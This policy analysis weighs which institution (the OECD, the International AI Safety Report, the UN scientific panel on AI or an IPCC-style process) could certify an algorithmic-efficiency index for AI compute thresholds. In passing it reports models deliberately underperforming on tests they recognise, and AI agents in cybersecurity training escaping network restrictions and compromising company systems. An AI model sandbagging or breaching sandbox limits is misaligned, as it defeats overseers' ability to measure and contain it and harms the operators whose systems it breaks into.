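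The manual works without being legally binding because the officials who run national R&D surveys help to write it and then use it at home. The OECD asks countries for data in the manual's categories and publishes the results side by side, with notes where a country has departed from the definitions. EU rules on R&D statistics also use these definitions, and some governments draw on them to decide which projects qualify for tax relief. A country that abandoned the manual would no longer be able to compare its R&D figures with those of other countries.

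A similar manual for training compute could specify whether developers should count failed runs, the compute used to generate training data, post-training and the larger model in distillation. A model's total depends on these choices, and agreeing on them doesn't require knowing the true rate of efficiency growth. Such a manual is probably the part of an efficiency index that the OECD is best equipped to provide.

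The comparison with R&D is limited. French statistical authorities can measure R&D spending in France, but training methods spread across borders, so an efficiency index describes the state of the art worldwide. If each country applied a common manual to its own developers, the results would be comparable but would still differ. To produce a single index, countries would have to send their data on individual models to the OECD, which would do the calculation.

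Another difficulty is how slowly definitions are revised. Thirteen years passed between the sixth and seventh editions of the Frascati Manual. Post-training went from a minor part of model development to a major source of capability in far less time, and a definition that left it out would soon have misled regulators.

### Working papers and texts that members adopt

OECD publications differ widely in authority. The cloud study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues is a working paper, which presents researchers' findings without committing the OECD's members to them. The 2023 blueprint carries more authority because the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of government delegates, approved it in December 2022. That approval cleared the report for publication but did not oblige any country to follow it.

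Only the Council, on which every member country has a seat, can adopt the OECD's formal legal acts. Under the OECD's founding convention, decisions bind members, while recommendations, such as the 2019 AI Principles, carry political weight but are not legally binding. Both need the agreement of all members, but a country can abstain without blocking the others, and the act then does not apply to it.

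If the OECD published an efficiency index as a working paper, legislators would have a figure to cite, but no government would have agreed to use it. A Council recommendation could commit members politically to one method. The Council would be too slow to negotiate each new value, so it would need to approve the method once and leave the yearly calculation to the staff or a committee. Committees can move faster, and in November 2025 one approved a paper by written procedure, without a meeting.

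The OECD already publishes some numbers of this kind. Governments that support their exporters with loans have agreed on a formula for the minimum interest rate. The OECD publishes the resulting rates every month, and EU law makes them binding in the EU. But those rates come from bond yields, which anyone can look up. An efficiency index would require staff to make judgements, and small changes in those judgements could move the threshold several-fold.

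### Membership and the absence of China

The OECD's members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most EU countries. The United States has objected to giving the UN authority over AI. It might find the OECD easier to accept, since no Council act can bind it without its consent. But the same rule would let the United States stop an index it disliked.

China is not a member of the OECD. This matters more for an efficiency index than for most statistics, because the OECD's economists find that nearly all leading models come from the United States or China. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model reached the top level of capability at a fraction of its rivals' development costs. An index that tracks the least compute needed for a given capability depends on data from developers like DeepSeek. The OECD could use what Chinese companies publish,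 as its cloud count already does, but it could not ask the Chinese government to collect and submit confidential figures.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) gives some countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Senegal, a place in the OECD's discussions of AI, though not a vote in its Council. Governments launched GPAI in 2020 to support practical work on AI, and in 2024 it joined with the OECD in a single partnership. China belongs to neither GPAI nor the OECD.

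Non-members sometimes adopt OECD standards anyway. In 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. China reports R&D spending in categories close enough to those in the Frascati Manual for the OECD to publish its figures alongside members' figures. Non-members can also formally join some OECD acts, as India and Brazil did with a binding decision under which countries accept one another's chemical safety tests.

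These precedents make it plausible that China would use an OECD definition of training compute, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept an OECD index. Each government can interpret general principles for itself, and R&D statistics impose no duties on companies. A new index value, however, could subject Chinese developers to regulation based on a baseline and tests that their government had no part in choosing.

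## Assessment under a single chair: the International AI Safety Report

China is not a member of the OECD, but it nominated an expert to advise on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States declined to back that edition. Unlike OECD work, the report is written by a group of independent researchers under one chair, who review published evidence and decide what to write without needing any government's agreement.

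### How the report is made

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The IPCC inspired the report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Montreal AI institute Bengio founded. An interim version came out in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

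More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the writing team has just over 30 members. Specialists outside the team comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes for comment to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the panel's members. The writers consider all the comments and adopt the ones they think appropriate.

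The panel gives "technical feedback only", so its members have no veto, and governments do not approve the text as they do IPCC summaries. The writers jointly have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The report nevertheless carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, the other contributors or the governments that supported it.

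Such a disclaimer is normal for a review of research, but it would not suit a certified index, because a developer disputing a threshold would want to know who vouches for the figure.

### The 2026 figures for compute and efficiency

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A chart they take from Epoch AI indicates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

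The International AI Safety Report gives a central estimate of threefold a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency and does not rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. It cites one study from 2024, apparently the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That study's original interval for the halving time of the compute required, 5 to 14 months, equals 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, which roughly matches the report's range. But the study's later version has a wider interval, equal to about 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

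That estimate also leaves out post-training, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a growing source of capability gains. Anson Ho, a member of the report's writing group, published his own best guess of tenfold a year in the same month as the 2026 edition. His figure counts all stages of training, so it does not contradict the threefold one. Over four years, however, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.2 × 10^24 at threefold a year and to 10^22 at tenfold.

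The report's own figures are hard to reconcile. Bengio and colleagues write that if efficiency keeps growing at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But growth of sixfold a year would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold over four years. The table applies each figure to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP set in 2026.

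| Figure in the 2026 edition | Fall in compute needed by 2030 | Threshold in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold a year | 1,296-fold | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| "10-100x less compute" | 10- to 100-fold | 10^25 to 10^24 |

The last row corresponds to yearly rates of about 1.8 to 3.2, which is the lower part of the range.

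The compute projections have a similar problem. One passage gives 125-fold growth by 2030 and another roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, reaching 125-fold takes three years and reaching 3,000-fold takes five. A technical supplement gives a 10,000-fold increase between GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, and the largest models of 2030, which is less than fourfold growth a year.

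These slips hardly affect the broad message that compute and efficiency are both rising fast. They would be serious in an index, because the arithmetic there decides which models the law covers. They got through a review by dozens of specialists, which suggests that expert comment on a long text can't replace recalculating each number.

Bengio and colleagues also use the twofold-to-sixfold range to mean different things in different passages: past improvement, the rates consistent with the data, and the improvement they expect in each coming year. They also define efficiency more broadly than an indexed threshold requires, since they count reductions in the compute used to run a model as well as to train it.

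The International AI Safety Report calls estimates of efficiency "highly uncertain" because data is limited on training improvements, new model designs and better ways of running models. It concludes that regulators need rules that can cope with rapid changes in the resources AI development requires, and it recommends monitoring the rate of algorithmic innovation. This is close to the case for an indexed threshold, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

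Their discussion of investment adds to that case. The compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If revenue disappoints, companies may increase their compute more slowly, and progress would then depend more on better methods. That would weaken Erben and colleagues' objection to lowering thresholds.

Bengio and colleagues usually report expert disagreements without resolving them, which a custodian could not do. For instance, they cite a pilot study on whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave it 8%. The report also includes four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

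### Publishing between editions

The team has shown that it can publish more than once a year. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, explained that AI was changing too quickly for a single yearly publication. The update dealt mainly with capabilities. Within about a year, leading systems had gone from completing software tasks that take people 18 minutes to completing ones that take over two hours, in both cases with a 50% success rate. The update attributed the recent gains largely to new post-training methods and to letting models compute for longer on each answer.

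A custodian would need to react to this kind of change. The team described the change within months but did not measure how much training compute the new methods saved.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, reviewed safeguards and risk management. It reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

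The updates are quicker partly because they are shorter and cover fewer subjects. They also seem to have had fewer readers before publication. The first update names five people who commented, while the 2026 edition lists more than 60 informal reviewers as well as the organisations that commented.

No more updates seem to have appeared since. *Second key update* (2025), a web page that Australia's Department of Industry revised in June 2026, still counted only two. As of December 2026, the team is not known to have announced a third edition or another update. If it keeps to its earlier timing, the next edition would be due in early 2027. Irregular updates suit a review, since the writers can publish when there is something to report, but developers planning a training run months ahead would need to know when the next index value was coming.

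### Strengths and weaknesses as a custodian

The report's main advantage is its contributors' expertise. Besides Ho, they include Jean-Stanislas Denain, an author of the Rosetta Stone paper, and Jaime Sevilla, whose data on training compute the OECD used in its 2023 blueprint. Both were informal reviewers. Few institutions could assemble a group better able to judge a proposed index. But a panel that certified an index would also need members who did not work on the estimates behind it.

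Companies that a threshold would cover, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also reviewed the 2026 edition. Their comments are valuable because the companies know things that outsiders don't. The report's writers can weigh these comments as they see fit, but if the comments could change a legal threshold, the custodian would probably have to publish them with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

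The team does not collect data on training compute from developers. Bengio and colleagues complain that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build the most advanced models, and the team has no legal power to demand this information. It can commission some new work, as it did with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. It could also commission efficiency estimates from researchers, but those estimates would still depend on what developers chose to disclose.

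Its legal basis is also weak, because no treaty or statute requires anyone to produce the report. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the British government commissioned it, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Mila provides some of the staff. The British state owns the copyright but licenses others to reuse the text freely. If a future British government withdrew its support, the report would need a new host, and any law that relied on it for an annual figure might be left without a new one.

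Even a well-funded team could stop covering efficiency. After consultation, the International AI Safety Report narrowed its 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. A review benefits from the freedom to change its scope, but a custodian of measurements would have to keep publishing the same series even if its chair lost interest in it.

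Giving one chair responsibility for the report speeds up decisions but ties the report's reputation to the chair's. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, dismisses such fears. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A developer caught by a falling threshold could use his views to attack an index that depended on his judgement, even though those views don't make the efficiency figures wrong. An index based on a fixed formula would be less open to that attack.

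### Which governments back it

Countries support the report mainly by nominating a member of its advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 did so, including Britain, China, India, Japan, France, Germany, Brazil and Kenya. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, and India presented the report at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. This support does not commit a government to accepting the findings or to using the report's numbers in its laws.

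The United States supported the 2025 edition, which named the US Department of Commerce. The country commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed when the report came out. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international commitments more generally. American researchers still took part, including members of the writing group from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

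The refusal fits Washington's wider opposition to international authority over AI, which extends to global standards, as Nextgov reported in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Yet the United States still cooperates on some technical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists it among the ten members of an international network on measuring and evaluating AI. American officials might therefore accept an index as a measurement but reject any obligation to use it.

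### Independence from governments

Governments do not have to approve the report, which can also be its best qualification. They have reasons to want particular values for an efficiency index. A government with large AI companies might favour a low index, which keeps the threshold high and leaves more models outside the law. Another might want a high index to constrain foreign rivals. If they all had to approve the number, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it had been negotiated.

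The 2026 edition offers some evidence that the arrangement works. The United States, which has the most AI computing power, refused to sign, and the team published anyway. If the report had needed every government's consent, the United States could have delayed the text or demanded changes. Britain could exert pressure as host, but its staff provide operational support and the writers control the content.

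This argument is strongest for questions of fact. Once everyone has agreed on a test, a baseline and a way of counting compute, independent researchers are better placed than diplomats to judge how much efficiency has risen. The argument is weaker for choosing the test, baseline and counting rules, because evidence alone cannot settle those choices. Governments that had no say in them could still prefer their own index, even if they fully trusted the researchers.

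## Assessment by an appointed panel: the UN scientific panel on AI

The UN scientific panel on AI gives governments slightly more influence than the International AI Safety Report does. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members and defines their task, but no government approves what they write. The resolution defining that task, 79/325 of August 2025, is four pages long and does not mention measurement.

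### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly asked the panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Combining published estimates of algorithmic efficiency would probably count as analysis. Training models to measure efficiency would be new research, and collecting confidential compute figures from developers arguably would be too.

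An early outline by the United Nations (2025) would have let the panel "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps", but the final resolution contains no such power. Even the dropped wording concerned what countries lack rather than how fast AI is improving, so acting as custodian of AI progress measurements would go well beyond either text.

Pooling published estimates also involves choices that others could contest. For example, eight central estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from Gundlach's 1.6-fold for small models to MIRI's weighted average of 60-fold. Their geometric mean, the usual average for growth factors, is about 6.1. Without the two MIRI figures, which come from the same data, it is about 3.55. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the threshold after three years would be 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP using the first average and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times higher, using the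 second. Because the studies measured different things, the panel could not use a statistical rule to choose between these averages.

The annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN's *FAQ* adds that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. An index value seems to meet this condition, because a finding that efficiency has risen ninefold since a base date doesn't prescribe where a government should set its threshold, or whether it should have one. Legislators have already written figures from non-prescriptive climate science into law.

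The conventions behind the value are harder to reconcile with the mandate. By choosing the tests, the pass mark and the baseline, the panel would help decide which models the law covers. It could avoid this by publishing values for several sets of conventions and letting governments choose, but they might choose different sets, which a single index is supposed to prevent.

A yearly value would fit the panel's main duty, which is to present a report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly gathering of governments and other interested parties. However, the reporting dates depend on other UN meetings. The first Dialogue was in July 2026, and the second is due ten months later, in May 2027. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a threshold that matched the state of the art in July 2026 would be almost seven times too high by May. If efficiency grows threefold a year, it would be 2.5 times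 too high. A statute could reduce the error by applying the last measured growth rate between reports. The panel could also correct a value between reports by publishing a thematic brief, which it may do on a single subject when it thinks it necessary, but nobody could require it to.

The resolution provides no new money. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Such donations might pay for a small team working from published data, but they could not pay for training experiments near 10^26 FLOP, since a leading training run costs about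 $500 million.

The panel's future is also uncertain. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review during the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, all the members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution does not specify whether they can serve again. A legislature that relied on an index from the panel could lose the panel or find 40 new people in charge of the method. But the review is an obvious occasion for governments to add an index to the panel's duties. They would probably have to guarantee the panel's funding and let it collect data as well as review research.

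The remaining provisions raise smaller questions.

| Provision | Consequence for an index |
|---|---|
| Members serve in a personal capacity | No government could properly instruct a member to support a value |
| At most two members per nationality or affiliation | No country or company could form a large bloc |
| Working groups and informal outside advice | A small technical group could do the calculation, but outside researchers would have no formal role |
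| Updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year | Governments could question the method without having to approve it |
| Non-military matters only | The panel could not assess efficiency gains in military AI |
| Disclosure of interests | Members must declare ties to developers, but the resolution does not require them to stand aside |

### The members and the appointment vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates to the Assembly. The 19 women and 21 men have backgrounds ranging from machine learning to ethics and policy. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

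This mix suits a panel whose subjects include farming, elections and child safety, but only some of the members could judge an efficiency estimate. The limit on nationality stops the countries with the most at stake from dominating the panel, but it may also reduce the number of members who know how leading developers train their models. Two members are American and two are Chinese, while by the panel's own figures, institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025.

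The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' official meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* gives the result as 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. The other 72 UN member states did not vote.

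According to the Associated Press, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" by the UN and complained that the selection lacked transparency. Her main objection was about who should govern AI. That objection would be stronger against an index that changed legal thresholds than against a report that governments are free to ignore.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority could direct the panel to certify an index even if the United States objected. The OECD's Council could not do that, because any member can block its decisions. But the Assembly could not make the United States use the index, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, might keep its own.

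China's support gives the panel an advantage over the OECD, which China has not joined. But Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. An index would compete with these demands for the time of the panel's 40 members, who have other jobs.

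### What the Preliminary Report shows about the panel's methods

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its Preliminary Report in about three months, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027, so the Preliminary Report may not be typical of the panel's later work.

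The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect anyone to endorse every point. This works for a long report, because a member can support the whole while doubting particular sentences. It works less well for an index, because a member who rejects the number rejects the whole index. The panel would need a rule for choosing one value, such as a vote or the median of the members' estimates. A median would limit the influence of a few extreme views, but it would turn the index into a survey of opinion.

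The panel has published no such rule. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that readers cannot tell what level of agreement counts as consensus or what happens to minority views. They also argue that the panel smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

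Measurement is one of the report's main concerns, and several of the problems it describes would distort an efficiency index. Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests during training, so their scores overstate their capability. This would make the measured efficiency gain too large and the threshold too low. The panel also warns that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make the threshold too high.

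The panel wants evaluators to test whole systems as people use them, including the tools, the setting and the users. This makes sense for judging risk, but an efficiency index relates capability to the compute used to train a model. If a developer connects an unchanged model to a better search tool, the system may score higher even though training has not become more efficient.

The report's charts of AI progress come from Epoch AI. One tracks the best scores on three difficult tests. Another uses the Epoch Capabilities Index alongside "time horizons" from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete by itself, measured by how long a human expert would need. The table gives the rates of progress in the second chart.

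| Measure | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.1 points a year | 15.3 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR time horizon | Doubling every 6.6 months | Doubling every 4.6 months | October 2024 |

Neither measure accounts for training compute. The faster progress could come from larger training runs, better methods or models that compute for longer on each answer, and the chart does not separate these causes. Because many efficiency estimates already rest on Epoch AI's data, an index that the panel certified from the same data would have more authority but add little independent evidence. Tucker and colleagues similarly object that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

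The Preliminary Report contains almost nothing on algorithmic efficiency. It does not estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling, and it does not discuss compute thresholds. The thresholds it discusses for advanced models are risk limits that companies set for themselves. Its closest references to efficiency are passing mentions of new training techniques and of improving algorithms, software and hardware together. It cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report several times but neither repeats nor assesses that report's estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year. Efficiency is also missing from its list of evidence gaps and from the planned topics for future briefs, which include the environment, child safety and financial markets.

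The panel found that countries lack comparable standards for evaluating AI and that their rules sometimes contradict each other. A shared index would address this problem, but the panel proposes shared evidence and closer coordination, not a common measure of efficiency.

Like the International AI Safety Report, the Preliminary Report contains numerical slips. According to the main text, roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the date as 1945 and the share as "over 60%", and omits that the figure covers only the United States.

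### The first thematic brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, about two months later. The panel released it unedited and promised to list earlier versions below any updates. A custodian could publish revised index values in the same way, so developers could check which value applied on a given date.

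The panel worked this quickly partly because it could draw on existing disclosures by the two companies, an inquiry by METR and wider research. No comparable evidence exists for the efficiency of the newest models, since developers seldom publish their training compute. The brief contains no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is, whereas a custodian would have to give a number.

### Rules, interests and independence

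The panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke's June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Briefs are therefore a poor place to publish a figure with legal consequences unless the panel adds a separate check.

A larger problem is that the resolution doesn't explain how the panel should make its rules. Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, an account of the negotiations, supports this, reporting that the June 2025 draft gave fewer details about the panel than earlier versions. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules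 and then administer them, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of member governments decides the procedures.

This freedom has some value for an index, because the panel could adopt a method without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree. But the next co-chairs could replace the method just as easily. Before relying on the index, a legislature would want to know how much notice the panel gives of changes, who checks the calculation, and how a developer can challenge an error.

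The panel would also need stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the panel did not publish individual declarations with its report. Tucker and colleagues contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database of such disclosures. They also want to know how much each donor gave and on what conditions, but stress that they have no evidence of undue influence. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

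Four industry employees among 40 members are unlikely to control a broad report, but one of them could have considerable influence in a working group of five or six people calculating an index. Disclosure would not be enough in that case, and the panel would have to exclude anyone whose employer trains models near the threshold.

Governments also tried to keep the panel independent of the UN. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for money and for authority over AI, so governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to support the panel alone. That office still coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from other agencies. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation because the office has its own policy role.

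Oweke still regards the panel's freedom as an advantage. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. As a result, the panel can publish findings that governments dislike, and it can do so every year, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise 729-fold over a six-year cycle.

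This freedom also means that no government has committed itself to the panel's conclusions. Oweke argues that the panel must earn acceptance through open procedures, visible independence and a range of perspectives. That may be enough for a report that informs debate, but the developing countries that asked for a role in guiding the panel could fairly object if its members chose an index's conventions without them.

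## Approval by governments: how the IPCC reaches consensus

The developing countries that wanted a role in guiding the UN panel already have one at the IPCC, where all 195 member governments decide what each assessment will cover, comment on the drafts and agree on the wording of the summary. The scientists do no new research for these reports; hundreds of volunteers assess thousands of published papers, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) explains. Their conclusions should inform policy without prescribing it.

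### From outline to plenary

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. A report passes through five stages:

1. **Scoping.** A meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The elected scientists who lead the work choose among them, aiming for a spread of views, regions and experience.
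3. **Expert review.** The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. **Government and expert review.** Both groups comment on a second draft for at least eight weeks. Governments later send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
5. **Plenary.** Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary together.

Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who help the authors deal with the comments. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

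Political disagreement begins at the first stage, when a report is outlined. Some oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on the author's observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022.

### Three levels of endorsement

Governments do not check every IPCC document equally closely. The rules define three levels of endorsement, and some documents receive none.

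| Level | What governments do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report, and overview chapters of methodology reports |
| Acceptance | Agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through each line | Full assessment, special and methodology reports |
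| None | Comment on drafts | Technical papers |

The full reports are too long and technical for delegates to negotiate, so the authors remain responsible for the chapters. After acceptance, they may change the chapters only to make minor edits or to match the summary. They must list these changes, but delegates can still alter the chapters indirectly by negotiating the summary. An efficiency index would need the opposite rule, under which the published value always follows from the calculation.

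### When one government objects

Formally, a single government cannot veto a finding. Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles asks members to make every effort to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on a report, they explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. Scientific disagreements go into the report itself. Procedural disputes can go to a vote under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. Lead authors must also record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus, as the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, notes in slides published by ENSSER (2025), a network of scientists.

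In practice, delegates try hard to avoid recorded dissent. According to De Pryck, the report's authors respond to an objection by defending the sentence or suggesting new wording. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room. A dispute among many delegations goes to a formal contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The plenary then considers the result, and silence counts as agreement. If the disagreement remains, governments can record it in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence. They can hardly rewrite the sentence against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism.

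In 2014, government delegates removed a graph from the draft summary on cutting emissions, part of the IPCC's fifth assessment. The graph grouped countries' emissions by national income. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several did not want the summary to present countries in a way that could affect those talks. The full report kept the analysis, but authors complained that they had produced a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Grouping countries by income was a convention, much like the choice of a baseline for an efficiency index, and governments objected to it because of its consequences.

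Governments have also fought over single numbers. When they approved the sixth assessment's synthesis summary in 2023, China tried to remove the finding that carbon emissions must fall by two-thirds within 12 years to limit warming to 1.5°C, but accepted the same figures in a chart, according to Quartz. That compromise worked because a summary can present an unwelcome number less prominently. An efficiency index has only its published value, and if governments delete that, a law that depends on it cannot be applied.

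### What approval buys, and what it costs

The main benefit of approval is that governments then find it hard to disown the text. Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the fourth assessment because they had approved it. Participants generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in later climate negotiations. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing among policymakers. The UN's biodiversity panel has copied the procedure.

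Governments can approve a summary and later distance themselves from it, however. In 2018 the United States helped approve the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then asked for a note in the minutes that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. A government could likewise approve an efficiency index and then decline to use it.

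Researchers disagree about how much approval weakens the science. John Houghton, who helped lead early assessments, maintained that governments had never changed a summary for political reasons. Social scientists have since documented attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to stress the remaining uncertainties, and have argued that governments add caveats and vague terms until some statements convey little information. Authors may also leave out findings they expect governments to reject. But De Pryck finds that most government comments make the text clearer, and authors can resist the others. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day.

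Much of this evidence comes from participants and observers. It shows that governments sometimes weaken or remove findings, but not how often they do so. This risk would be greater for an efficiency index, because published estimates already range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A delegate who wanted a particular value could probably find a study to support it, and authors defending a different value could not claim that the evidence ruled out the delegate's.

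### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Governments have to agree on the timetable for an IPCC assessment as well as its text. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments have failed to agree on its timetable at five sessions in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and, in March 2026, Bangkok. In earlier cycles they settled the timetable within two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

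Governments disagree about whether all three main reports, on climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, should come out in time for the second "global stocktake". This five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement is due to end in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that have resisted this timeline.

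Supporters of the faster schedule point out that, under the Paris Agreement, countries are to use the best available science. The Netherlands warned that late reports would be much less relevant to policy. Saint Kitts and Nevis denied that the schedule was rushed, noting that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last one.

Opponents reply that governments with small staffs cannot review several long drafts at once, and that researchers in poorer countries need more time to publish work the reports can cite. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that India said its concern was the meaningful participation of developing countries' scientists. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC has a wider purpose than supplying the stocktake. The scientists leading the reports answer that the reviews overlap on purpose, so that experts can see related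 drafts together.

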